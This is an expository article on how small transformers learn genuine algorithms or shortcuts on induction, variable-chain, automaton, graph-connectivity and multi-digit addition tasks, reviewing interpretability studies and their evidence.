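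Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raise that token's probability. This test works well for language models, where repeats occur at many distances. It would be a poor test for Mooraj's network, because a head following the distance rule would meet both conditions if the repeated sequence had a period of eight.

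Stronger evidence comes from replacing a head's attention with the pattern that a proposed explanation predicts. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this with two-layer attention-only transformers in a replication published alongside the work of Olsson and colleagues. Forcing the early head to attend only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating it. For the induction head, a simple pattern of attention to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. These results support the basic account of the circuit but leave about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

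### Similar losses, different continuations

Another hobbyist's study used the weights to predict failures before testing for them. The sequences had 24 letters, made of a six-letter block repeated four times. The networks had no MLPs and only 5,000 to 10,000 parameters. One had two layers. Another had a single layer with "smeared keys", a device from Olsson and colleagues that mixes each position's key with the one before it:

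new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j−1)

The number *s*, between 0 and 1, is learned separately for each head. The mixture gives a head information about the preceding token, so even a one-layer network can form an induction head.

Neither network had fully solved the task. The test losses were 1.24 for the one-layer network and 1.40 for the two-layer one. Random guessing among 26 letters gives a loss of 3.26 per letter. Because the first block is unpredictable, even a perfect network would score about 0.8 if the test losses are averages over all 24 letters.

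The researcher then examined the direct path, which runs from the embedding to the final scores without passing through any head. In both networks, this path lowered the score of whatever letter the network had just read. This usually helps because a letter seldom follows itself, but it should worsen predictions on a block such as AABBCC. As expected, both networks had a loss of 2.31 on such sequences. These are valid sequences from the training distribution, but only about 1 in 17,600 random blocks has this form, so they barely affect the average test loss.

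The prediction was right, though the two-layer result has another possible cause. In AABBCC, the first A is followed by another A and the second by a B. An induction head that matches a single letter can't distinguish these cases, so it would do badly on this block even without the effect of the direct path.

Another test used sequences that begin with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF. The weights and attention patterns led the researcher to expect that the two-layer network would continue with the opening block, XYZRST, and the one-layer network with the more recent one, ABCDEF. The losses on the last 12 letters were as follows.

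| Continuation | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRST, twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEF, twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The networks behaved very differently despite their similar test losses. The prediction for the two-layer network was clearly right, but the one for the one-layer network was only weakly supported, since a loss of 0.73 is not much better than 0.99. The researcher had said the one-layer network copies the letter five places before the current one, which is the distance rule for a block of six. A network that strictly followed this rule would get the first six letters of the XYZRST continuation wrong, and its loss would probably be far above 0.99, so the one-layer network presumably matches letters as well.

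The two-layer network isn't a clean induction circuit either. An induction circuit would read A, find the earlier A and copy B, so it should do well on both continuations after their first letter. A loss of 6.42 is about twice the loss from random guessing, which means the network confidently predicted something else. Copying from the opening block by position would produce this preference, and Mooraj's random-prefix test would be a good way to check for it. The researcher was less confident about this network's algorithm than about the others.

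### When position is the right method

AABBCC also shows that matching by content is not always the better method. Matching two letters instead of one solves that case, but a network cannot use a short match to determine how far it has got through a run of 300 identical letters. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that had to copy a string and then output an end marker. When all the letters are identical, the difficulty is stopping at the right point, which requires some form of positional information.

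Guo and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with five standard ways of handling position, on strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that limit, none averaged more than 26% accuracy on strings of identical letters. They also trained a two-layer network with four first-layer heads, designed so that each could record the distance from a marker as a remainder after division by a different number (5, 7, 11 or 13). A distance of 100, for example, gives remainders of 0, 2, 1 and 9. No two distances below 5,005 (5 × 7 × 11 × 13) have the same four remainders, so the second layer can use them to find the next letter or the end of the string.

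This network copied perfectly at every tested length up to 2,000 letters. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, it still copied 98% of random strings correctly. At 5,008, the first length tested beyond the point where the remainders begin to repeat, accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%. This collapse is good evidence that the network uses the remainders. Within its range, copying by position is the genuine algorithm, because it keeps track of the place in the string, which repeated letters don't reveal.

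A network may also combine the two methods. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) examined a small model with two heads in its first layer and one in its second. Some attention went to the markers around the string, which can indicate a position, and some went to tokens at a fixed distance, which supply local context for matching. The paper also shows a failure at length 100, which is within the training range. The last head attended to the correct tokens but, at regular intervals, also gave high weight to wrong ones nearby.

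### How varied data selects the rule

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, worked out when training should favour matching over position. In their task, a trigger token appears twice, and the network must output the token that followed it the first time. Each sequence has ℓ₁ irrelevant tokens, then the trigger and its output, then ℓ₂ more irrelevant tokens, and then the trigger again.

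In training, the two gaps are always equal. If both have length ℓ, the second trigger is at position 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at position ℓ + 2, the middle of the sequence. A network can therefore ignore the first trigger and copy the middle token. Unequal gaps expose this shortcut. With gaps of 1 and 5, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 3, but the shortcut copies the token at position 5.

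What matters is how varied the gaps are across training sequences. If q(ℓ) is the probability of gap length ℓ, Kawata and colleagues define the *max-sum ratio* as

R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ ÷ sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths

If every gap has the same length, R is 1. If lengths from 3 to 8 are equally likely, R is 0.27. If the lengths range from 13 to 18 instead, R is 0.20, so longer gaps help even when the range is no wider.

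Kawata and colleagues prove that R has two thresholds, both of order 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of different trigger tokens. Below the lower threshold, the trained network is right for every combination of gaps that fits in its context, and above the upper one it fails on some. The theorem doesn't give the thresholds' exact values.

Each training example strengthens two links in the attention weights, one from the position of the second trigger to the middle position and one from the trigger to any token that follows the same trigger. The positional link that is strengthened depends on the gap length, but every example strengthens the same matching link. The ratio R compares the strongest positional link with the total that goes to matching. Using several triggers divides the matching signal among them, which is why a larger *n* requires more varied gaps.

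Longer sequences take more computation, so Kawata and colleagues also derived the distribution that brings R down to 1/*n* with the least computation. It uses only the lengths from 1 to *n*, with probabilities proportional to length. For four triggers, the lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 would have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

The one-layer experiments used 8,192 training examples for each matrix and ranges of gap length between 3 and 15. Accuracy on unequal gaps tended to rise as the range widened, and reaching high accuracy required a wider range when there were more triggers. When the range was narrow, the networks often output the middle token, which is the mistake the shortcut would produce.

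The theory simplifies the problem in two ways. The one-layer network receives each token's predecessor as part of its input, so it doesn't have to learn the first half of the induction circuit, and training updates each weight matrix in just one large step. Kawata and colleagues therefore also trained three-layer transformers in the usual way, without the predecessor in the input and with a single trigger. Wider ranges again improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced the positional errors, though the change was less sharp.

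These results give a better reason to suspect a shortcut in Mooraj's network than Mooraj's own interventions do. Every block in Mooraj's data had length eight, so the distance never varied. But the tasks differ, and the theorem does not apply directly to a network that must continue a whole block.

Varying the block length only helps if the network can form an induction circuit. In *1 layer induction heads and some research*, the blocks were 16 to 48 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 256. An ordinary one-layer network spread its attention over positions roughly one block back. Its loss on the repeated part fell from about 5.7 to 2.8 and then stopped improving, and its attention to the correct source tokens never rose above about 0.06. A two-layer network trained on the same data formed an induction head, and its loss eventually fell close to zero.

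## Chains of variables and connected graphs: how training data selects a shortcut

A network can continue a repeated block with one lookup, by finding the right earlier token and copying it. Some tasks need a chain of lookups, each depending on the one before, but a network may learn to get the answer while skipping most of the chain.

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, designed a task of this kind. LEGO stands for Learning Equality and Group Operations. In the main version, every variable is either 1 or −1. Each clause sets a variable to plus or minus 1, or to plus or minus another variable, and the clauses come in random order:

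a=+1; b=-a; e=+b; d=-f; c=+d; f=+e

The network has to give the value of every variable. Working along the chain, a is 1, b is −1, e is −1, f is −1, d is 1 and c is 1. (The paper prints different values for c, e and f, apparently by mistake.)

A network could get c right without working out b, e, f or d. Because c is the last variable in the chain, its value is the product of all the signs, which is 1 if the number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. Here there are two minus signs, so c is 1. The last variable is easy to spot because it appears only once, while all the others appear twice.

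Counting minus signs is an exact shortcut for the last variable because every input in the task is a single unbranched chain. It fails if the chain branches. In `a=+1; b=-a; c=-a`, c is −1, but there are two minus signs, so counting gives +1.

### BERT and ALBERT on the same chains

Zhang and colleagues compared two 12-layer transformers: BERT, which has separate weights for each layer, and ALBERT, which applies one layer's weights 12 times. They trained both from random starting weights on 120,000 chains of 12 variables, numbered 0 to 11 in chain order.

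In one experiment, the loss covered all 12 variables, and both networks learned them. In another, the loss covered only variables 0 to 5, although every input contained all 12 clauses. The second setup tests longer chains, and untrained position vectors can't explain a failure because clauses from the end of the chain can appear anywhere in a training input.

Both networks again learned the variables they were trained on. On variable 6, BERT did only somewhat better than chance. ALBERT was nearly perfect on variables 6 and 7 and better than chance on 8. ALBERT clearly did better, but only for two or three extra steps.

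Zhang and colleagues suspected that ALBERT had learned something like a loop, in which each pass through the layer works out one more variable. Extra passes would then let it follow the chain further without more training. They trained a linear probe at each layer to read the variables' values, and found that the layer at which a value became readable rose more steadily along the chain in ALBERT than in BERT. Training ALBERT with a random number of passes, from 6 to 12, helped it follow the chain further. Its advantage doesn't seem to come from having fewer parameters, because a BERT narrowed to about the same size could not learn even variable 2.

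Other results fit the loop less well. A BERT model pretrained on ordinary text did very well on chains of 20 variables after LEGO training on the first 14, even though a 12-layer network that works out one variable per layer should not be able to finish a chain that long. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such networks may have found a more compact method than the loop.

### Evidence for sign counting

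When the loss covered all 12 variables, both networks learned variable 11 before almost all the others. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the networks were perhaps counting minus signs. As accuracy on variable 11 first rose, it fell on a variable the network had already learned (3 in BERT, 2 in ALBERT). Accuracy on variable 11 then dropped too, before rising again along with the rest. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the network learning the shortcut and later replacing it with a method that works on every variable.

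They also suggest that some networks fill in the chain from both ends. Once c is known, the clause c=+d gives d, and d=-f then gives f. This procedure is valid, and it roughly halves the number of steps on a 12-variable chain.

To test whether the shortcut does harm, they trained some networks on variables 0 to 4 and 11, and others on variables 0 to 4 alone. The networks that also trained on variable 11 did worse on the next untrained variables, mainly variable 5 in BERT and variable 6 in ALBERT, even though they had strictly more information. This is good evidence that learning the end of the chain separately interferes with learning the middle. It doesn't show that the separate method is sign counting, since any other method for variable 11 might compete for the same weights.

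Sign counting also cannot explain why BERT extended less far than ALBERT in the earlier experiment. The loss there covered only variables 0 to 5, so training never rewarded a correct answer for the last variable.

Two changes to the starting weights removed the signs of the shortcut. One was to start from the published BERT and ALBERT weights, pretrained on ordinary text. These models learned variable 11 no earlier than the others. The pretrained BERT had some heads that attend to other copies of the same token and some that attend to nearby tokens. Following a chain requires both kinds. The first connects the b in b=-a with the b in e=+b, and the second connects b with e inside a clause.

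The other change was to give a new network these attention patterns directly. Zhang and colleagues trained two heads in each layer to produce the patterns on random tokens, then trained the network on LEGO. It learned in a similar order to the pretrained networks, so that order does not depend on knowledge of language. Zhang and colleagues speculate that a network with these heads learns the whole chain before the shortcut has time to form.

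All the evidence for sign counting comes from which variables a network learned and when. If a network gets variable 11 right while still getting variables 7 to 10 wrong, it probably isn't working through them. Counting signs is the obvious alternative, but nobody looked for the count inside the network.

Branched inputs would be a better test. Zhang and colleagues list several on which counting would fail, though their experiments used ordinary chains. As with the changed block lengths in the copying task, the specific wrong answers would be more informative than the accuracy. On a=+1; b=-a; c=-a, a network that counts signs should give 1 for both b and c, when the correct value for both is -1.

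An even better test would be to patch between two chains that differ in one sign near the middle, using a network at the stage where it has learned variable 11 but not the variables just before it. If the network follows the chain, the effect of the changed sign has to pass through the later variables, so patching the residual stream at their positions should flip the answer for variable 11. If it counts signs, the same patch should leave the answer unchanged.

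### Following a value through the network

Wu, Geiger and Millière ran this sort of test on a similar task in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025). Each program had 16 lines, such as b=8, q=b and z=q, followed by a query for one variable. The answer was one to four steps away, and the other lines were distractors. The network was fairly large, with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters.

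Early in training, the model's accuracy jumped from 12% to 56%. At that point it mostly gave the number on the first line, or the number on the second line if there was one. It was right on over 90% of the programs whose answer was on line 1. This shortcut worked because the program generator was biased toward long chains, which tend to start near the top. After much more training, accuracy rose above 99.9%.

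Wu and colleagues then changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from 8 to another digit, and ran the network on both programs. They patched the residual stream from the changed program's run into the original program's run, one position and layer at a time, to find where the network carried the number.

In the fully trained network, successive layers moved the number along the chain, from the 8 to the b in q=b, then to the q in z=q, and then to the query. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses part of its method instead of learning each step separately.

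There was an exception when the number was on line 1 and the chain had at least two steps. The number then mostly went straight to the final position after the first layer. Patching it there changed the answer more than 80% of the time, from early in training to the end. Despite its nearly perfect score, the network had therefore kept an early shortcut and built a step-by-step method on top of it. The account is also incomplete, because on four-step chains the signal disappeared after the second link.

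Nobody has published a trace like this for sign counting in LEGO. Such a trace would show whether the model computes the last variable's value through the other variables or directly from the signs.

### The shortcut under further training

Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, returned to BERT and ALBERT and trained them on several LEGO tasks in turn. The variables in these tasks stand for positions of a triangle, and each clause either reflects the triangle or leaves it unchanged. Each task uses two positions and one reflection that swaps them, so it has the same structure as the original task with 1 and −1. The networks were trained on four variables and tested on six.

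On the first task, both architectures reached 100% accuracy on the fourth variable. BERT was at chance on the fifth and sixth, while ALBERT did well on them. ALBERT then learned the second and third tasks faster than the first. BERT gained less from its earlier training, and one of its four runs never learned the new tasks. Both forgot the old tasks almost completely unless the training data included a few old examples, and 1% was enough.

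Redman and colleagues examined attention in smaller versions of the models, with six layers and one head per layer. In ALBERT, the tokens of each clause attended mostly to the preceding clause, as a loop would require. In BERT's later layers, all tokens attended mostly to a single token in the first clause, which Redman and colleagues interpret as a sign of a shortcut.

The ALBERT pattern is suggestive, but the researchers acknowledge that only a causal test could show that the network is running a loop. The BERT pattern is harder to interpret. A head that attends to one token in the first clause cannot be collecting the operations from all the other clauses, so if BERT does use a count, it must gather it somewhere else. Heads with nothing useful to copy also often settle on one fixed token, so this pattern may play no part in the computation. The poor results on longer chains show that BERT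 lacks a general method, but the attention maps don't show what it does instead.

After the second task, this attention pattern was only slightly weaker in BERT. Redman and colleagues then tried a harder test, in which one chain could combine operations from different tasks. The small ALBERT got about 35% on the fifth variable after learning the tasks one at a time, and nearly 60% if it also saw some examples from earlier tasks. It got 85% when trained on the full mixture from the start, and came close to that when each new stage of training combined the new task with the earlier ones in the same chains.

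The same gradual training did not work for BERT, which remained worse than a BERT trained on the full mixture from the start. Redman and colleagues conclude that the first task had taught BERT a shortcut that later data could not remove. That fits the results, but the full-size BERT had also failed to learn a simple second task in one run out of four, so some of the gap may come from unstable training. Ablating the suspicious attention pattern before and after the extra training would help distinguish these explanations.

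### Shortcuts that give exact answers

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, use "shortcut" in another sense, and theirs is the source of the term "exact shortcut" as used here. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time. Its new state depends only on its old state and the new symbol:

q(t) = δ(q(t−1), σ(t))

Here q(t) is the state after t symbols, σ(t) is the symbol at step t, and δ is the rule for changing state. Applying the rule directly to T symbols takes T sequential steps, which a transformer with far fewer than T layers can't do in a single pass. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a way to compute exactly the right states for every sequence of length T with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T.

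The simplest example is parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The state flips at each 1 and stays the same at each 0, so the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 gives odd, odd, even, odd. One transformer layer is enough to compute this. At the fourth position, a head that gives equal weight to all four symbols gets an average of ¾. Multiplying by 4 gives a count of 3, and the MLP can map 3 to "odd", so the network doesn't have to work out the earlier states. Counting minus signs in LEGO is the same calculation.

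Liu and colleagues proved that a shortcut exists for every automaton. Each symbol acts as a table that gives a new state for every old state. A network can combine neighbouring tables in pairs, making each pair into a single table, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight symbols take three rounds, and 100 symbols take seven. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of T, the number of symbols.

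Many automata can be built from counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be overwritten. A fixed number of layers can simulate any of these, however long the sequence is. Tracking five objects while someone shuffles them requires an automaton that cannot be built this way. If two classes of circuit differ, as is widely believed, no fixed number of layers can do this task for sequences of every length at reasonable width and precision.

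A proof that a solution exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best network got over 99% of the states right on new sequences. The table gives the best and median accuracy over 20 runs for three of the automata.

| Task | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
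| Position on a line of nine squares with a wall at each end | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Parity | 99.8 / 83.0 | 100 / 80.9 | 99.7 / 84.9 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Order of five shuffled objects | 11.8 / 11.0 | 19.7 / 16.5 | 51.8 / 37.6 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

The harder automata needed more layers, as the theory suggests, but the median run could do much worse than the best one. The scores also measure accuracy per state, so if errors were independent, a network scoring 99% would get only 37% of 100-state sequences completely right.

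### How trained versions go wrong

In the parity construction, the MLP has to map each possible count to odd or even, and it can learn this only for counts that occur in training. Liu and colleagues predicted that trained networks would fail on unusual counts.

The networks were trained on sequences of 40 symbols, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and then tested on sequences with different proportions of 1s. Their accuracy fell sharply as the proportion moved away from a half, and they did worse on sequences whose number of 1s was rare in training. A recurrent network, which processes the sequence step by step, kept perfect accuracy at every proportion.

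The networks had more trouble with low counts than with high ones, probably because they had learned to associate low counts with early positions. Every training sequence passes through low counts near its start, but fewer than one random sequence in a million still has five or fewer 1s after all 40 symbols. Shifting the positions at random during training improved accuracy on low counts a lot, which supports this explanation.

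This is better evidence for counting than Zhang and colleagues had, because the counting hypothesis predicted specific errors that step-by-step tracking would not produce. It is still indirect, because Liu and colleagues did not locate the count inside the parity networks.

The same test would be easy to run on LEGO. About one 12-variable chain in 4,096 has no minus signs, so only about 29 of the 120,000 training chains would be of this kind. A network that counts signs should do worse than usual on the last variable of such a chain, while one that follows the chain should do no worse than on any other.

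The parity networks also show how an exact shortcut can become a shortcut in the ordinary sense. In the theoretical construction, the MLP handles every count up to T, so it is always correct at that length, whereas the trained MLP handles the counts that its training data covered. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the count, an intermediate quantity that a step-by-step method doesn't need and that the training data may cover poorly.

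Performance also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Shifting the positions helped again but did not fully solve the problem. The network handled the longer sequences when it wrote out each state before reading the next symbol and had a bias towards attending to recent tokens. Writing out the states may not be enough by itself, because a network can ignore them and go on using the parallel method.

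Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that a one-layer transformer can learn to solve LEGO by writing out its steps. The method extends to much longer chains than those in training if exactly one operation leads from any given state to any other, as with plus and minus. If several operations can produce the same change, it extends only to chains a constant factor longer than those in training, though repeated training on the network's own solutions can increase the range.

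### Graph connectivity and the limit set by depth

In LEGO, the shortcut appeared when the data rewarded a correct answer for the last variable. Work on graph connectivity explains more precisely how data can favour a shortcut, because it also establishes what the network can compute.

A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. The task is to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them. The input is an adjacency matrix A, a grid with a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge and for each node paired with itself.

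*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* first describes two-layer transformers trained on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, where each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. On new random graphs, the models almost always predicted correctly, for every pair of nodes, whether the two were connected. But they almost never got every pair right when the graph was two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques of ten (groups in which every node is joined to every other).

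Whether two layers are enough depends on how long the paths in the graph are. The theory uses a simplified transformer with no MLP, in which each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. An entry in the matrix power Aᵏ is positive exactly when a path of at most k edges joins the corresponding two nodes. Attention multiplies three copies of the stream's contents, two to match queries with keys and one for the values, so a layer can turn Aᵐ into A³ᵐ. The network can therefore detect paths of up to 3 edges after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three.

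The diameter of a graph here is the largest number of edges needed to get from one node to another connected to it. With suitable weights, a simplified transformer with L layers is right on every graph of diameter up to 3ᴸ. With nonnegative weights and enough nodes, it must fail on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1, so 3ᴸ is called the network's capacity.

Trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. Two-layer networks were over 99% accurate for nodes up to 9 edges apart and unreliable beyond that. Standard two-layer transformers had the same limit. A chain of ten nodes has a diameter of 9, which is within this limit, so the failure on two chains was not due to a lack of layers.

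### Two channels in the weights

Renaming the nodes of a graph should rename the answers and change nothing else. If every layer of the simplified network has this property and the weights are nonnegative, each block of a layer's weight matrix must have the form pI + qJ. Here p and q are numbers, I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of all 1s. When the network matches nodes with one another, these parts contribute

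A(pI)A = pA²  and  A(qJ)A = q d dᵀ

where d lists the degree of each node, meaning the number of edges it has, plus one for its link to itself.

For nodes i and j, the term pA² is p times the number of two-step routes between them. This *algorithmic channel* builds up longer paths from layer to layer. The other term, the *heuristic channel*, is q times the product of the degrees of i and j. It gives a high score to any two nodes that each have many edges, whether or not a path joins them.

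On random graphs, the heuristic is often right because nodes with many edges usually belong to the same large connected component. It fails on a graph made of two separate cliques of ten nodes. Every node has degree 10, so the heuristic term is 100q for every pair, even when the two nodes are in different cliques. The algorithmic term is 10p for two nodes in the same clique and 0 otherwise.

Whether training increases q depends on the balance of examples. In the theory, a pair with score z has probability φ = 1 − e^(−αz) of being connected, where α is a positive constant. The gradient of the loss lowers a disconnected pair's score with strength α and raises a connected pair's score with strength α(1 − φ)/φ. The latter is about 0.01α when φ is 0.99, but 99α when φ is 0.01.

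A connected pair within capacity soon gets a high score from the algorithmic channel, and then has little further effect on training. If the pair is beyond capacity, the algorithmic channel contributes nothing however large p is, so the loss on that pair falls only if q increases. The gradient is very strong while the score is near zero. Disconnected pairs reduce q. If the training graphs are mostly within capacity, q therefore goes to zero and only the algorithm remains, but the heuristic survives if enough connected pairs are beyond capacity.

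### Leaving out the graphs that are too hard

This suggests the unusual remedy of removing the hardest graphs from the training data. More varied data favoured the general method in the induction task, but here some of the variety is harmful because the network cannot solve the hardest graphs with the algorithm.

The first experiments used one-layer simplified networks, which have a capacity of 3, and graphs of eight nodes. With unfiltered data, the weights came close to the predicted form even though the training didn't require it. Both channels grew at first, and then the heuristic channel shrank. When all the training graphs had a diameter of 3 or less, the algorithmic channel's share of the weights rose to nearly 100%.

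The networks did best when the cut-off was a maximum diameter of 3. With a maximum of 2, they learned to handle short chains but not longer ones, and with a maximum of 4, they struggled on both. Graphs at the limit of capacity therefore seem to be important. The filtering could let through a small share of harder graphs, and the networks still got every test chain right as long as the algorithmic channel made up more than roughly 90% of the weights.

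Filtering also worked on standard two-layer transformers. Those trained only on 20-node graphs with a diameter of 9 or less generalised to two chains of ten nodes and did better on the two cliques.

The evidence is strongest for the simplified networks, where the weights can be split into the two channels and measured. The proofs assume nonnegative weights and a particular loss, but the predictions also held in experiments that did not force the weights to be nonnegative. For the standard transformers, whose weights nobody has split this way, the evidence comes from their capacity limit, their near-symmetry under renaming and their behaviour on new graphs.

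Even after filtering, a two-layer network's genuine algorithm works only on graphs with a diameter of up to 9. On a chain of 11 nodes, the algorithmic channel gives the two ends a score of zero, so the network would wrongly classify them as disconnected. The heuristic can classify some of these distant pairs correctly, which is why training on unfiltered graphs keeps it.

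## Digit arithmetic: an algorithm confirmed and an algorithm only apparent

Adding long numbers also involves a chain, because a carry can pass from column to column. Exact procedures for arithmetic are easy to write down, so researchers can work out which values a network should contain and look for them. Two studies that did this got opposite results. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, analysed accurate networks, wrote down an algorithm that fitted what they saw, and confirmed much of it with interventions. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, started from a standard formula. Their probes found all of its intermediate values, but those values did not feed into the network's answer by the expected route.

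### Why one carry can change every digit

A transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to produce the leading digit first. These two sums show the difficulty:

99999 + 00000 = 099999
99999 + 00001 = 100000

The questions differ only in their last digit, but their answers differ in all six digits. Before writing the first digit, the network must determine that the units column produces a carry and that the other four columns all pass it on. A person working from right to left handles one column at a time.

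A column starts a carry when its two digits add up to 10 or more, and passes on an incoming carry when they add up to 9. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and 10 add up to 9. In a random five-digit addition question, the chance of a carry running from the units column to the front is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about 1 in 22,000. For ten-digit numbers it is about 1 in 2.2 billion.

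A network can therefore ignore long carry chains and still score well. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found a one-layer network that did this. For a typical digit of the answer, it combined information from that digit's column and the next two columns to the right. This is enough for 45 + 55 = 100 but not for 445 + 555 = 1000, where the leading 1 depends on a carry from three columns away. They predicted this failure from their analysis before testing for it. The procedure is a shortcut because it relies on long chains being rare. A one-layer network in the later study got 12,621 of a million questions wrong, for an accuracy of 98.7%.

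The order in which a network writes the answer's digits matters too. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a test set with at least 500 questions for each length of carry chain. Networks that wrote the units digit first were almost perfect at every length, but accuracy fell to 80% on chains of 20 carries when the leading digit came first.

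### Training on the rare cases

Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of their training questions to make the hard cases common. For addition, they changed some digits of one number so that the columns containing them added up to 9. For subtraction, they increased the share of questions with negative answers and of questions with two identical numbers. An early network had answered questions with identical numbers with −000000 instead of +000000.

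Training on more hard examples made a one-layer network learn faster but did not lower its final loss, and adding attention heads did not help either. The smallest design that clearly did better had two layers with three heads each. As with graph connectivity, training could produce the general method only in a network able to carry it out.

They trained 46 networks, nearly all with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and tested each on a million questions. They describe a network as 99.999% accurate if it got fewer than 10 wrong. Twenty-nine networks met this standard: 13 of the 16 trained on addition, 2 of the 7 trained on subtraction, and 14 of the 23 trained on both. The accurate networks could solve questions with long chains of carries, such as 5555555555 + 4444444448 = 10000000003. These networks cannot have stored the answers, because five-digit addition alone has 10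 billion questions and a training run used at most about 4 million.

The accuracy figure is weaker evidence about long carry chains than it looks. If the million test questions were uniformly random, only four or five of the six-digit ones would have a single carry passing through every digit. A network could miss all of these and still count as 99.999% accurate.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, measured how easily such errors can escape notice. For each number length, they trained 150 transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. None of the networks made errors on two checks, each covering up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. On a larger test, 1 of the 150 networks made errors at 8 bits, 10 at 10 bits, and 44 at 12 bits. The ten faulty 10-bit networks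 had a median of five errors each, and catching all ten with 95% probability would take about 3 million random test examples. Testing alone is therefore a poor way to show that a network adds correctly on every input.

### An algorithm that works from the left

Quirke and colleagues did not begin with an algorithm. They derived one from the attention patterns, ablations and component outputs of their accurate networks, and then tested it. It has four steps:

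1. For each column, add the two digits and keep the last digit of the result. This is the *base sum*.
2. Give each column a *carry status*: 1 if its digits add up to 10 or more, 0 if they add up to 8 or less, and U (uncertain) if they add up to 9. In the units column, 9 counts as 0 because no carry can come in.
3. Find the *resolved carry* out of each column. Starting from that column and moving right, take the first status that is not U.
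4. To get each digit of the answer, add the column's base sum to the resolved carry from the column on its right, and keep the last digit. The resolved carry out of the leftmost column is the leading digit.

For 47562 + 12439, the steps give the following values.

| | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 + 1 | 7 + 2 | 5 + 4 | 6 + 3 | 2 + 9 |
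| Base sum | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Carry status | 0 | U | U | U | 1 |
| Resolved carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the leading 0, the answer is 060001.

The network can combine statuses as it reads the columns from the left. Two U's make a U, and a U followed by a 1 makes a 1. The grouping does not affect the result, so the network can combine columns in parallel, as in the exact shortcuts for automata. Computer hardware uses the same three cases, which *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder* calls "kill", "generate" and "propagate". The procedure is exact for numbers of any length, so it is a genuine algorithm, even though few people add this way.

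Subtraction works similarly, with borrows instead of carries. A column needs to borrow if its upper digit is smaller, does not if it is larger, and is uncertain if the digits are equal. Once the uncertain columns are resolved, the answer is negative if the leftmost column needs to borrow. In 325 − 329, the first two columns are uncertain and the units column borrows, so the answer is negative. The network then has to subtract the upper digits from the lower ones and add a minus sign, which gives −004.

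### What the interventions confirm

The broadest evidence comes from an automated search of the 27 accurate networks that could add. For each sub-task, the program looked for a component that attended to the right digits and came after anything it depended on. For the carry status, the component's outputs also had to form three clusters. The program then ablated each candidate to check that the answers expected to depend on it got worse. The search found every required sub-task in all 27 networks.

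This supports the algorithm, but a search designed around one algorithm will tend to describe a network in that algorithm's terms.

Quirke and colleagues then tested whether the components they had found were enough to perform addition. In a five-digit addition network, they kept 48 of 152 components, counting each token position separately, and replaced the rest with their average outputs. The network retained 94% of its original accuracy, while random sets of the same size retained none. When they used resampled values instead of averages, the network retained only 62%. The 48 components clearly account for much of the full network's near-perfect accuracy, but not all of it.

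The strongest evidence concerns the resolved carry, which Quirke and colleagues studied in four networks. They patched in values from a second question so that only the deciding carry changed, as it does between 555555 + 444444 and 555555 + 444445. This flipped exactly the answer digit it should have, while patches that preserved the carry did not. They also patched single connections and found that several heads pass the carry to an MLP at the position where the network outputs the answer digit, though no single head was necessary.

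When they gradually moved this MLP's input from its "no carry" value to its "carry" value, the output switched abruptly from one digit to the next. The algorithm requires this, since a carry is either 0 or 1. The result held for addition networks of five sizes, from 5 to 13 digits.

| Part of the algorithm | Main evidence | Causally confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Base sum | Search and ablation in 27 networks | Partly: the components matter, but nobody has tested their content as closely |
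| Carry produced by a single column | Patching in four networks | Yes, as a choice between carry and no carry |
| Separate "uncertain" value | Three clusters in component outputs | Not clearly |
| Resolved carry reaching the answer | Patching of components and connections in four networks | Yes |
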